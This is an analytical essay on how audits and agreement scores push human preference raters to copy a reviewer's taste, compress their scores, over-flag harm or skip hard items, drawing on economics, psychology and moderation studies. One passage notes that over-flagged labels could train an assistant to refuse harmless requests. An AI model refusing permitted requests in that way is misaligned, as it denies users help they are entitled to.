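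The reply is right about part of what the model counts as bias. Learning to predict a reviewer improves a rater's labels when he is closer to the intended standard than she was. Suppose the intended standard gives 1 point for warmth, the rater gives none, and the reviewer gives 1.5. Learning to predict him reduces her error from 1 point to half a point. If he instead gives 2.5 points, her error grows from 1 point to 1.5.

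How she predicts him also matters, because she may have learned the wrong rule, as with the correction on the pasta question. If the warmer response is usually the longer one, a rater who picks the longer one will score almost as well as one who looks for warmth. Predicting the reviewer is therefore harmless only if she does it by applying the standard to the responses.

The reply is strongest on rules that the project is entitled to make, such as a word limit or how to rank warmth against brevity. A reviewer can't decide matters of fact, such as whether hot water shrinks wool, or what users in different countries prefer. A project that wants to record how those preferences differ loses that information if raters learn to predict the reviewer.

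### Prendergast's theory of yes men

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) is the classic economic analysis of this problem. In its model, a firm wants to know something, and an employee can find out more about it by working harder. Her supervisor has a rougher estimate of his own, and she has some idea of what it is. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that if nobody will ever learn more than these two estimates reveal, the supervisor can only reward her for coming close to his. Preference work often meets this condition, since many comparisons have no answer that anyone could look up later.

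On a flat wage, the employee has no reason to distort what she finds, but also no reason to work hard. If the firm rewards her for agreeing with the supervisor, she works harder but also shifts her report toward what she thinks he believes. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that employees stay honest. He also found that pressure to conform is likely to centralize decision-making, presumably because a supervisor learns less from a report that partly repeats his own opinion.

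An invented example shows how much information can be lost. A boss wants to know how long a project will take. His own estimate is typically off by two weeks, and his employee's by one. If she reports her estimate honestly, he can combine the two and expect to be off by about 0.9 weeks.

Now suppose she has heard a rumor about his estimate and will earn a bonus for coming close to it. The rumor is typically off by two weeks. Her best prediction of his estimate gives 44% of the weight to her own finding and 56% to the rumor. He can't subtract the rumor, because he doesn't know exactly what she heard. Even if he knows the weights and makes the best use of her report, he will be off by about 1.6 weeks. He would have been off by two weeks without her, so the bonus removes most of the benefit of asking her.

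In the simplest version of the theory, any reward for agreement is enough to make her distort her report, because lying costs her nothing. Most people do dislike reporting what they don't believe. Suppose a rater weighs the penalty for missing the reviewer's rating by *w* and her dislike of departing from her own view by *c*, and both grow with the square of the distance. Her best report is then

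m = E[t | x] + b × w / (w + c)

If the two weights are equal, half of the reviewer's bias enters the rater's label. If the project makes a mismatch matter four times as much to her, 80% of it does. The threat of removal gives her a much stronger reason to abandon her own view than a comment on one item does.

Stronger incentives can also make a rater read more carefully, so the net effect depends on the size of the reviewer's bias. Suppose a strict threshold cuts the average squared error of raters' own estimates from 1 to 0.7 but leads raters who had been completely honest to add 80% of the reviewer's bias to their labels. If the bias is half a point, the total squared error falls from 1 to 0.86. If it is a full point, the total rises to 1.34, so the labels get worse even though raters are working harder. Some of the extra effort may also go into studying old corrections instead of checking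 facts, since both raise an agreement score.

Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and honesty. They dispute the claim that firms must choose between the two. In the example of the boss, something like this could work if he asked the employee for her finding and the rumor separately, calculated the prediction himself and paid her according to how close it came. A lie about either one alone would make the prediction worse and reduce her pay.

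Ewerhart and Schmitz show that the conflict isn't inevitable, but the calculation requires knowing how reliable each piece of information is, and a preference form has no place for the rater to record what she thinks the reviewer will say. An ordinary agreement score does nothing to avoid the conflict.

### Scoring raters against one another

A project could leave out the reviewer and score each rater by how often she agrees with her colleagues, but she would then have the same reason to predict their labels. Suppose she notices a subtle error in a response and expects seven in ten colleagues to miss it and prefer that response. She can expect to match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time if she reports the error and 70% of the time if she hides it.

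Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules, called peer prediction, that are meant to reward honesty when no right answer is available. One rule pays two raters when their labels match on the same item and subtracts the rate at which their labels match on unrelated items, so a rater who always chooses the first response earns nothing.

Suppose raters are right 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and see pairs in which either response is equally likely to be better. Two honest raters' labels then match 68% of the time on shared items and 50% of the time on unrelated ones, a difference of 18 points. If her colleagues are honest, a rater with no special knowledge of an item does best by being honest too, which makes honesty an equilibrium.

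But if everyone chooses the longer response, raters match on all the shared items and on half of the unrelated ones, a difference of 50 points. This is also an equilibrium, and it earns raters almost three times as much, even though their labels record only which response is longer.

The truthful equilibrium therefore requires each rater to expect honest labels from the others. It also requires that when she finds A better, she thinks the others are more likely than usual to find A better too. This second condition fails when a rater knows she has caught an error that most people miss, which is when her label would be most valuable.

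### Learning the pattern of the answers

Gold items can teach raters to predict answers even without a reviewer. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested whether the mix of answers among gold items changes how people label. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether products matched the searches of an online retailer's customers. For example, an iPhone case does not match a search for "iphone". Workers could choose "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". The right answer for 83% of the results in the test was "Not Matching".

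The researchers randomly divided 255 workers into five groups, which differed only in the mix of right answers among their training items. Workers had to get through 20 of these items before starting the task, and then got five more for every 20 results they judged. When they made a mistake, they immediately saw the right answer and why it was right. Those who made too many mistakes received a warning and then lost access to the task. Only 116 people passed the training.

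| Share of "Not Matching" among training answers | Average worker's accuracy | Share of "Not Matching" results that workers labeled correctly | Share of "Not Matching" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 91.5% |

Workers chose "Not Matching" more readily when it had been the right answer more often in training. Le and colleagues infer that honest workers learned the pattern and applied it to new items. Judging from the figures, workers appear to have used the label on roughly 64% of the results in the first group and 75% in the last. This difference of about 11 percentage points is modest given that the training mixes differed by 76 points, so most labels still depended on the results themselves.

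Accuracy alone would have been a poor way to tell which workers were reading. The average worker in every group scored below the 83% that someone could get by marking everything "Not Matching". Individual workers were most accurate when their training had the same mix of labels as the test. But when Le and colleagues combined five workers' labels by majority vote, that group reached 85%, compared with 87.7% for the group with the most balanced training. A majority vote can't correct mistakes that most workers make in the same direction.

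The groups were small, and Le and colleagues reported no tests of statistical significance. Workers who saw few "Not Matching" items in training also had less practice at recognizing them, so guessing from the pattern may explain only part of the difference. Some workers may have done an earlier version of the task, in which about 80% of the answers were "Matching".

Preference raters could learn a similar pattern about length. Suppose the longer response wins in 80% of a project's gold items, or odds of four to one. A rater reads a new pair and finds that the content favors the shorter response by three to one. If she combines the two, the odds favor the longer response by four to three.

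This reasoning is sound if longer responses are better that often in the project's ordinary work. But if the person who chose the gold items simply liked long answers, she has adopted his taste.

### Accountability to known and unknown audiences

Psychologists have studied this problem as accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify a judgment to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that accountability can reduce bias, increase it or make no difference. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgments. People who know the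 audience's views in advance tend to shift their own views toward them.

One of the experiments behind this conclusion shows both effects. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on capital punishment and three other political issues. Some were told that their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal or conservative or did not describe at all. Half of the people wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, with these results:

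| Expected audience | Opinion (7 is most liberal) | Complexity of written thoughts (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 4.68 | 2.05 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 |

The complexity score measures how much people considered different sides of an issue and connected them. People who didn't know the audience's views scored highest, and their opinions stayed close to those of the anonymous group. People who knew the audience's views shifted their own opinions toward them.

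People who gave their opinions before writing down their thoughts did not shift those opinions significantly toward either audience's views. But those who expected to justify their opinions wrote less complex thoughts than the anonymous group, apparently because they were defending what they had already said.

Tetlock and colleagues found that people shifted only when they had time to think first, and that the thoughts they wrote down partly explained the shift. The researchers had expected people to shift without much thought, as an easy way to avoid an argument. They concluded that people had tried to see the issue from the audience's side and had adopted some of that view. A rater who has read months of corrections may likewise come to prefer what her reviewer prefers, without deciding to submit a label she disagrees with.

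On projects that require written reasons, it could matter whether raters write them before or after choosing. Writing them first may make a rater consider both responses more fully if she doesn't know who will audit her, but if she knows the reviewer's taste, it may draw her toward it. Nobody has tested this on preference raters, and the experiment differs from their work in important ways, since its participants gave political opinions, which have no right answers, to someone with no power over their pay. More complex thoughts are also not necessarily more accurate, although Tetlock's earlier experiments found that accountability to an unknown audience reduced overconfidence and the influence of first impressions.

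*Do the Right Thing* provides some evidence from people doing their own kind of work. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for a process from accountability for an outcome. An agreement score holds the rater accountable for an outcome, with the reviewer's label used in place of the right answer. A project would hold her accountable for the process if it checked whether she had verified factual claims and applied the relevant clauses of the guide.

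Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that process accountability usually did better than outcome accountability in experiments. It led people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities more realistically and waste less money on failing plans. One likely reason is that people don't learn how to be right just by being told to be right. But in one study, outcome accountability worked better on tasks that require people to weigh everything together, as some preference comparisons probably do.

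Patil and colleagues also identify a flaw in the comparison. In most of the experiments on process accountability, participants didn't know which methods the evaluators considered good, but those accountable for outcomes often knew the standard. Some of the apparent benefit of judging the process may therefore have come from not knowing the evaluator's views. Many of the process groups also got to explain their thinking in an interview, while some of the outcome groups got only a bonus for good results, which may have felt less respectful.

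Patil and colleagues expect that process accountability could simply make people conform to the approved method in an organization where everyone knows it. Auditing raters' reasoning reduces their incentive to predict which response the reviewer would choose, but it can create an incentive to predict which reasons the reviewer likes. For example, if raters know that the reviewer grading their written reasons likes the phrase "addresses the user's underlying need", they will probably use it often.

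### Guessing what the requester wants

People who label data for a living have described this kind of guessing to researchers. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a framework for documenting how people labeled a dataset, reviews earlier work on the relationship between crowd workers and requesters, the people who commission the labels. Workers often assume that the requester knows more than they do, since the requester supplied both the data and the categories. When an item is ambiguous, they are therefore likely to try to judge it as the requester would, often without knowing much about what the labels are for. Díaz and colleagues cite a single study for this and did not measure it.

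*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. It concludes that, in poorer countries, the threat of losing pay makes workers suppress their own cultural views and guess "what the requester wants". The paper calls this performative alignment.

The claim has less support than the size of the review suggests. Munir and colleagues cite only three of the papers for it, all mainly qualitative studies of data workers' experiences. Interviews and fieldwork are good evidence that some workers think this way and of their reasons for doing so, but they can't show how common it is or how many labels it changes. Most of the work also involved labeling other than comparing AI responses, although preference raters who depend on a reviewer's approval face a similar pressure.

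Both reviews also cite measurements, but on related questions. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, which shows how common the threat is but not how workers respond to it. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialized material. Munir and colleagues attribute the difference to the volunteers' motivation in one place and to their personal experience of the subject in another, so the result can't show that the paid workers were guessing what someone wanted.

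The experiment by Le and colleagues did measure a change in labels, but its workers had learned which answers were common, not what a particular person liked. None of this research counted how often people submitted a label they disagreed with. Ordinary datasets can't show this either, because they record only the label a rater submitted, not the one she would have chosen if nobody were going to check.

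## Safer labels under threat of a bad audit

Conservatism here means choosing the label least likely to bring a penalty, even when the rater thinks another label is more accurate. A rater can protect her score this way without knowing her reviewer's taste, as long as she knows how the project counts mistakes.

### Five ways to play safe

Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure medicine. Response A says yes without reservation. Response B warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests asking a pharmacist. The rater thinks B is much better but had a bad audit last week.

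A rater who prefers B but fears a bad audit could mark B as only slightly better, or call the pair a tie, so that her label is never far from the reviewer's choice. If the form asks for a separate score for each response, she could give A a 3 instead of the 1 she thinks it deserves. She could flag both responses as harmful because both discuss drugs. She could skip the item, if the project allows that. She could also choose B and write 200 words citing three clauses of the guide, when one sentence would be enough.

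Any of these can also be honest. A rater may think B is only slightly better, or need 200 words to explain a difficult choice. Her label is conservative only if she would have chosen differently without the threat of a penalty.

A rater can raise her score by skipping hard items. If she matches her reviewer on 65% of hard items and 80% of easy ones, the rates at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other, she can expect a score of 72.5% on an even mix of the two. Skipping every hard item raises that to 80% without any improvement in her judgment, and the project gets no labels on the items where it most needs them.

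Long justifications do less damage to the label, but they take time to write and read. They may also make raters less willing to doubt their own judgment, since people in the accountability experiments tended to defend opinions they had already given.

### The cut-off for flagging harm

Over-flagging follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, in the rater's estimation, that a response is harmful. If she flags it, she risks a false alarm, and her expected penalty is (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm. If she passes it, she risks a miss, and her expected penalty is *p* × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

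p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If wrongly flagging a response and missing a harmful one are equally bad for the rater, the cut-off is 0.5, and she flags any response that is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is nine times as bad for her, the cut-off falls to 0.1.

Suppose she rates 1,000 responses and estimates the risks correctly. She gives 900 of them a 2% chance of being harmful, 80 of them a 20% chance and the other 20 an 80% chance. Fifty are harmful in all, and the cut-off affects her flags as follows:

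| Cut-off | Flagged | Harmful responses caught | False alarms | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 32 | 68 | 18 |

With the lower cut-off, she catches twice as many harmful responses, but more than two-thirds of her flags are now wrong. If a developer trains on those flags, the assistant may learn to refuse harmless requests like those behind the 68 false alarms.

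Penalties can be unequal in practice even if the guide treats both mistakes as equally serious. If reviewers audit 20% of the responses that raters pass but only 5% of those they flag, a miss is four times as likely to be caught as a wrong flag, and the rater's cut-off for flagging falls to 0.2. Few raters know these audit rates, so most probably have to guess the penalty they risk with each mistake. A rater who overestimates the penalty for a miss will flag too much even if the real penalties are balanced.

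### Why extreme scores disappear

Many people would think it fair to count a score as a match if it falls within one point of the reviewer's. On a five-point scale, this rule has an unfortunate effect:

| Rater's score | Reviewer's scores that match it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5 |

If an audit counts a label as a match when it is within one point of the reviewer's, a 4 matches every reviewer rating that a 5 does, plus a 3. A rater who cares only about her audit score therefore has no reason to give a 5 or, by the same logic, a 1. She prefers a 3 to a 4 whenever she thinks the reviewer is more likely to give a 2 than a 5.

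The rule also rewards raters who don't read the responses. If the reviewer gives 80% of responses a 2, 3 or 4, a rater who always answers 3 will average 80%. She will pass a 20-item audit with an 80% threshold about 63% of the time.

The same thing happens on a comparison form with five options. "A slightly better" matches every reviewer answer that "A much better" matches, plus a tie, so strong preferences disappear from the labels. A tie matches mild preferences in both directions, which makes it attractive to a rater who can't tell which response her reviewer will prefer.

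Counting only exact matches would remove this incentive, because a rater would do best by giving the score she thinks most likely. But it would also penalize differences of degree.

### What compressed labels cost a reward model

The loss function in OpenAI's summary project used only the rater's choice, so a reward model trained that way is unaffected when a rater marks "slightly better" instead of "much better". Ties do more damage. If eight in ten raters honestly prefer response B to response A, the reward model can learn from their choices to score B higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. If all ten mark a tie to be safe, the model learns that the responses are equally good if the developer counts a tie as half a vote for each, or learns nothing about the pair if the developer discards ties.

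A developer who wants to use the strength of a preference can subtract a margin *m* from the difference in scores:

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m )

Suppose *m* is 2 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", and the model currently scores the preferred response one point higher. Training then pushes the two scores apart with strength 1 − σ(1 − *m*), which is 0.73 for "much better" and 0.50 for "slightly better". If raters label every preference "slightly better", the push is the same whether the rejected response gives dangerous medical advice or contains a clumsy sentence.

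Compression also loses information when a developer infers preferences from separate scores. If a rater gives a 4 both to a response that deserves a 5 and to one that deserves a 4, the developer can't tell from the scores which is better. The developer could restore the original distances if raters had halved all of them, but can't separate the 5s from the 4s once raters have merged them.

### Central tendency among examination raters

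Researchers who study examinations use the term "central tendency" for scores that cluster around the midpoint of the scale, and "extremity" for the opposite pattern (Eckes and Jin, 2021).

Examination raters can also lose their jobs over a bad check. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert- and Supervisor-based monitoring systems*, studied 567 people who scored A-level papers, the main examinations for university entrance in England. Each rater sent ten scored scripts to a supervisor. A principal examiner had set the correct scores for five of them in advance. The rater picked the other five from her own pile, and the supervisor could see her scores while rescoring them. The examination board could dismiss a rater if doubts about her remained after further checks.

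A cautious rater could have picked scripts that were easy to score, but the board asked for scripts with a range of scores, and Baird and colleagues thought raters were too rushed to choose strategically. Raters' scores typically differed from the correct ones by 2.7% of the maximum score on papers that called for a single overall judgment, and by 1.4% on papers with separate criteria. A middle score is probably also most tempting for overall judgments, because the rater is least sure what the supervisor will think.

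Baird and colleagues measured how far each score was from the correct one but not in which direction, so their results can't show whether raters avoided the ends of the scale. Hoskens and Wilson found that essay raters drifted toward similar levels of severity. This isn't evidence of central tendency, because a harsh rater can become less harsh while still using the whole scale. Neither study tested whether monitoring narrows the range of scores a rater uses, so the effect of a within-one-point rule on real raters is still a prediction.

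Central tendency, the habit of giving mostly middle scores, is easy to overlook. A rater who gives nearly everything a 3 is consistent, so a project that looks only for inconsistent raters may count her among its steadiest. Yue (2011) compared several statistics for detecting central tendency and found that the spread of a rater's scores was among the more useful. Mean-square fit statistics, a standard measure of erratic scoring, did poorly. Spread is informative only if raters score comparable items, since someone with a batch of mediocre responses should give mostly middle scores.

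### How rejection shapes crowd workers' choices

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the person who commissions a task can reject finished work without paying or giving a reason. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which can shut them out of better tasks. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) studied how workers deal with this risk. For another study, they had asked 391 U.S. workers to comment on Amazon's terms, and 437 of the 1,092 comments dealt with rejection.

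Workers reported that they avoided unfamiliar requesters and chose short, simple tasks with clear standards over longer, less defined ones. Some abandoned a task halfway when it took too long for the pay. In a small example of defensive writing, one worker had used a character counter and "purposely written 50 characters over the minimum". Another said that workers spent much of their time researching how to avoid unfair rejections.

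McInnis and colleagues call these strategies rational in the current market, but argue that they hurt everyone in the long run because workers learn fewer skills and requesters can't get complex work done. For preference projects, the comments are fairly good evidence that people who fear rejection avoid ambiguous work when they can, but weak evidence about labels, since hardly any concern which answer a worker gave. The comments also can't show how common the strategies are, because two of the discussion topics, rejected work and rejection without pay, invited complaints.

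### Accuracy targets and content moderators

Moderators can rarely choose their tasks as freely. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, reviewed research and press reports on how the work affects them. Moderators had complained in open letters about high targets for accuracy and speed, and some told a reporter that "constant measurement for accuracy is as pressurizing as a quota". Steiger and colleagues explain this with a long-standing theory that work is most stressful when demands are high and people have little control. An accuracy target raises the demands and leaves moderators less freedom in how they meet them.

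The review makes it plausible that accuracy targets cause distress, but most of it concerns the effects of violent and disturbing content, which many preference raters seldom see. It doesn't measure whether distressed moderators make different decisions. Two of its authors worked for TaskUs, a company that sells moderation services, but that is unlikely to explain a finding that reflects badly on such companies.

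Interviews from India give more direct evidence about actual decisions. For *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), researchers at the University of Queensland and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi interviewed 16 commercial moderators and watched some of them work by screen-share. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), the moderators handled about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, an average of 19 seconds each. Companies also expected at least 95% accuracy.

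In an article about the study, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the researchers describe three shortcuts:

- An audio moderator skipped content that needed de-ranking, meaning that fewer users would see it. De-ranking took four steps, while removing a post took two. Impersonations and similar posts often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.
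- A moderator of text and images deleted every word that the software had highlighted, without considering the context. Her supervisor had told her to make sure none remained.
- Over time, moderators reduced long guidelines to a short list of unambiguous violations that they could remember and apply quickly.

The researchers conclude that insecure employment leads moderators to make decisions that protect their jobs. The second shortcut fits conservatism best, because nobody could blame the moderator for following the software. The first looks more like a response to time pressure, since the moderator said that de-ranking would take too long. With 16 interviews and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of this behavior would disappear if the companies relaxed the accuracy target but kept the workload.

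### Doctors after a memorable case

A rater who has just lost points for missing a harmful response may flag more of the responses that follow. The closest parallels are in medicine, but no study appears to have tracked how often radiologists who learn they missed a cancer then call women back for further tests.

Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, measured a similar effect among 7,370 emergency physicians at 104 hospitals for US veterans. The data covered 416,720 visits by patients with shortness of breath. One dangerous cause is a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. Physicians normally tested for it on 9% of visits. In the ten days after diagnosing a case, they tested 1.4 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), a relative increase of about 15%. Ly found no significant change over the following 50 days.

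These physicians had found the clot, and patients could not sue them for malpractice. The increase therefore suggests that a memorable case can make people more cautious for a while without any new penalty. Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were excessive or corrected a habit of testing too little. He cites earlier studies in which physicians also changed their practice after adverse events, which are more like a missed diagnosis.

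The feedback studied in breast screening is usually meant to reduce false alarms. Khan, Smith and Wason (2021), in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, describe an English hospital where some mammogram readers had for years recalled more than 5% of women, despite mentoring. The hospital asked these readers to review images they had wanted to recall but two colleagues had then judged normal. Their average recall rate fell from 5.3% to 4.7% when they were the first reader and from 5.6% to 3.9% when they were the second.

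Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, report on a larger group of British readers who worked through practice cases chosen to show which features don't need further tests. Recall rates fell significantly among the 317 who also took the regular tests before and after.

Neither study had a randomized control group. The hospital's readers also learned from cases where colleagues disagreed with them, so the result partly measures agreement with colleagues. Without figures on missed cancers, a lower recall rate could mean better judgment or just a higher threshold for recalling patients.

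*Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall During Screening Mammography* (Carney, Abraham and colleagues, 2012) reports a less successful randomized trial. A one-hour online program showed American radiologists their own audit results alongside national benchmarks and their peers' figures, and covered how malpractice worries might affect their decisions. Recall rates did not fall. After adjustment for earlier rates, radiologists who completed the program had 11% higher odds of recalling a woman than the control group (95% interval 0 to 23%). That comparison included only 41 radiologists, some of whom had not completed the program, so the increase may not be real. The trial still gives a reason to doubt that audit feedback alone can undo established caution.

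### Anxiety or a response to penalties

An anxious rater and a calculating one can submit the same labels. The calculating rater judges responses as well as ever but moves her cut-off to suit the penalties. Worry affects the anxious rater's judgment, and she may see harm where there is none, lose concentration or put off decisions. McInnis and colleagues describe mostly calculation and Steiger and colleagues mostly distress, but neither study separates the two.

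Balanced penalties should be enough to change a calculating rater's labels, but an anxious rater may need more time or a more secure job.

Probability estimates would probably be the best way to tell calculating raters from anxious ones. A project could have raters estimate the chance that each response is harmful before they label it, pay them for accurate estimates, and hide the estimates from their reviewers. If a response has a 20% chance of being harmful, a calculating rater will say 20% and flag it anyway, while an anxious rater might say 60%.

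A project could also change the penalties on a random set of items and tell raters which ones. If false alarms and misses on those items carry the same penalty, a calculating rater should return to a cut-off of 0.5 at once, while an anxious rater may stay cautious for some time, even on items she knows nobody will audit.

A lower cut-off for calling a response harmful leads to more false alarms but fewer misses, as in the table above. If both kinds of error increase, the rater has become worse at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. The Queensland researchers reported that moderators removed innocent content and also left problematic content online. A lower cut-off alone is unlikely to explain both, which is another reason to suspect haste.

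Ly's study suggests also checking how raters label unrelated items. After diagnosing an embolism, physicians did not order significantly more thyroid tests or hand X-rays, so they had not become more cautious about everything. A rater who misses a response that encourages self-harm and then flags more responses about self-harm may have learned something, but if she also starts marking ties on questions about grammar, anxiety is a better explanation.

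Questionnaires could measure anxiety directly. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist factors influence mammography recall rates* describes a study that compared 61,198 screening exams with 13 radiologists' answers to questions about their aversion to risk, stress over uncertain diagnoses and worries about malpractice. Even with that many exams, 13 people are too few to separate the effect of anxiety from other differences between them. For instance, radiologists who read fewer than 1,250 exams a year were more likely to recall women, and they might also be more anxious because they have less practice. A preference project with hundreds of raters could separate these effects better, particularly if it measured anxiety before anyone received an audit result.

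### When caution is what the project wants

A low cut-off is sensible when a miss really is much worse than a false alarm. In the example with 1,000 responses, if a miss harms the project nine times as much as a false alarm, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the total harm from 310 to 230. If the two are equally harmful, it raises the total from 38 to 86.

A project may therefore need different cut-offs for different kinds of harm. A response that might contain instructions for making a poison is worth flagging even at a 10% chance or less, but a joke that might be tasteless is not. A rater can't make that distinction if every missed flag takes the same number of points off her score.

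How low the cut-off should be also depends on what happens after a flag. When a radiologist recalls a woman, she gets further tests, which usually settle the question. Similarly, a low cut-off does less harm when a flag sends the response to a second person than when the flag goes straight into training.

Breast screening also shows the risk of counting only one kind of mistake. Britain set maximum recall rates of 7% for a first screening and 5% for later ones, but experts had not agreed on a minimum, according to RSNA's *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers*. The study it describes found that lower recall rates were associated with more cancers found between screenings. The researchers therefore consider a minimum rate a reasonable goal, according to the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *Fewer mammography recalls associated with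 higher rates of breast cancers found between screenings*. A preference project that penalizes only false alarms would likewise push its raters toward missing harmful responses.

Caution rarely helps when raters judge how much better one response is than the other. If a rater marks a tie because she is afraid to choose, it looks the same in the data as a valid tie from a rater who sees no difference. A separate "not sure" box would let her admit doubt without claiming that the responses are equal, provided that ticking it doesn't count against her.

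## Convergence on senior raters' taste

When one reviewer audits a whole team, his taste can influence every rater on it, including those who never try to predict his judgments. A project that pays five people to judge the same responses may then get little more than one person's opinion.

### How one reviewer's taste spreads

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. Response A explains it in two sentences. Response B gives the same correct advice under three headings, with a bulleted list of supplies and a summary. The guide asks for "clear and complete" answers, which could favor either response. The senior reviewer likes long, formatted answers, so he marks B as better.

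In this invented project, 70 of every 100 comparisons are clear because one response has a serious fault. The other 30 are close calls between a long, formatted answer and a short, plain one. A new rater agrees with the reviewer on 95% of the clear comparisons. On close calls, the rater chooses the long answer 90% of the time and the reviewer chooses it half the time, so they agree on only half.

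If the reviewer audits 100 of the rater's comparisons, he will correct 18 or 19 of them, and 15 of those will be close calls. In nine out of ten of those close calls, he will tell her to prefer the longer answer. She already gets most of the clear cases right, so most of his corrections teach her his taste, though he may believe he is teaching her the guide.

Promotion can spread the same taste even if nobody learns anything from corrections. Raters differ from the start in how they handle close calls, and this affects their scores:

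| How often the rater chooses the long answer on close calls | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 81.5% |
| 70% | 86.3% |

All three raters are equally good at spotting serious faults. A manager who promotes the highest scorers to reviewer will choose mostly people like the rater in the bottom row, even if he has no opinion about long answers and doesn't know that preferring them raises a rater's score. If raters who scored below 80% were removed, people like the one in the top row would also be the most likely to lose their jobs.

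Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 people who label data for companies in India, mostly images for self-driving cars. Labelers who were promoted to checking other people's work typically moved up after about six months. One checker usually covered four or five labelers and looked at every attribute in every file, so a checker's habits could influence the same few people every day. Wang and colleagues don't report how companies chose whom to promote. Agreement with earlier checkers plausibly counted, but there is no direct evidence of it.

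Some projects do select labelers by agreement when hiring. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes a dataset of comments about the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. Candidates had to reach a kappa of 0.65 in a qualifying round before they could label the comments, and all 14 did. Anyone who later fell below the required level had to retrain and qualify again. When two labelers disagreed, a senior validator reviewed the comment.

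### Tastes that outlast the reviewer

A reviewer's taste can survive his departure if the people he trained go on to train others. *Norm change over subject generations* describes a laboratory version of this, a 1961 experiment in which Jacobs and Campbell placed confederates in small groups judging a visual illusion. The confederates exaggerated their estimates, and the other members went along with them. The researchers then gradually replaced the members until nobody left had ever met a confederate. The exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last confederate left, but in every version of the experiment it shrank sharply toward what people normally report.

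The same would happen on the kettle project if managers promoted people at random. The original reviewer chooses the long answer 40 percentage points more often than an untrained rater. If raters pick up half of their reviewer's extra preference for the long answer, the next reviewers will choose it 20 points more often than an untrained rater, the ones after them 10 points, and so on toward zero.

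Promotion by agreement stops the decline. Suppose the raters with the highest scores already leaned toward long answers by 10 points more than their colleagues. If *s* is the share of the lean that raters learn and *d* is the extra lean that promotion selects, then

next reviewers' lean = s × current reviewers' lean + d

If *s* is 0.5 and *d* is 10, the lean falls from 40 points to 30, then 25, and settles at 20. The project's reviewers still choose the long answer in 70% of close calls long after the first reviewer has left, and it may be that none of them knows where the habit came from.

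The calculation assumes that *d* stays the same, which is roughly true when audits are large, because the raters who lean furthest toward long answers score highest whenever their reviewers lean that way even slightly. In small audits, chance has more influence on who gets promoted, so the taste fades further. Jacobs and Campbell didn't promote anyone for agreeing or threaten anyone's income, so their results may understate how long a taste lasts at work.

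### How labeling companies settle disagreements

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how people in companies decide what a label should be. They spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews there and at other firms. When they asked what quality meant, people said, in different words, that it meant doing what the client expects.

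In Buenos Aires, labelers took their questions to a reviewer. If the reviewer couldn't answer, the question went to the team leader, then if necessary to the quality assurance department and the client. Workers at both companies settled doubts this way more often than by discussing them with one another, so a question on which colleagues might have disagreed got a single answer. The Sofia company also called labelers into "alignment meetings" when their labels were inconsistent, which its founder described as "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

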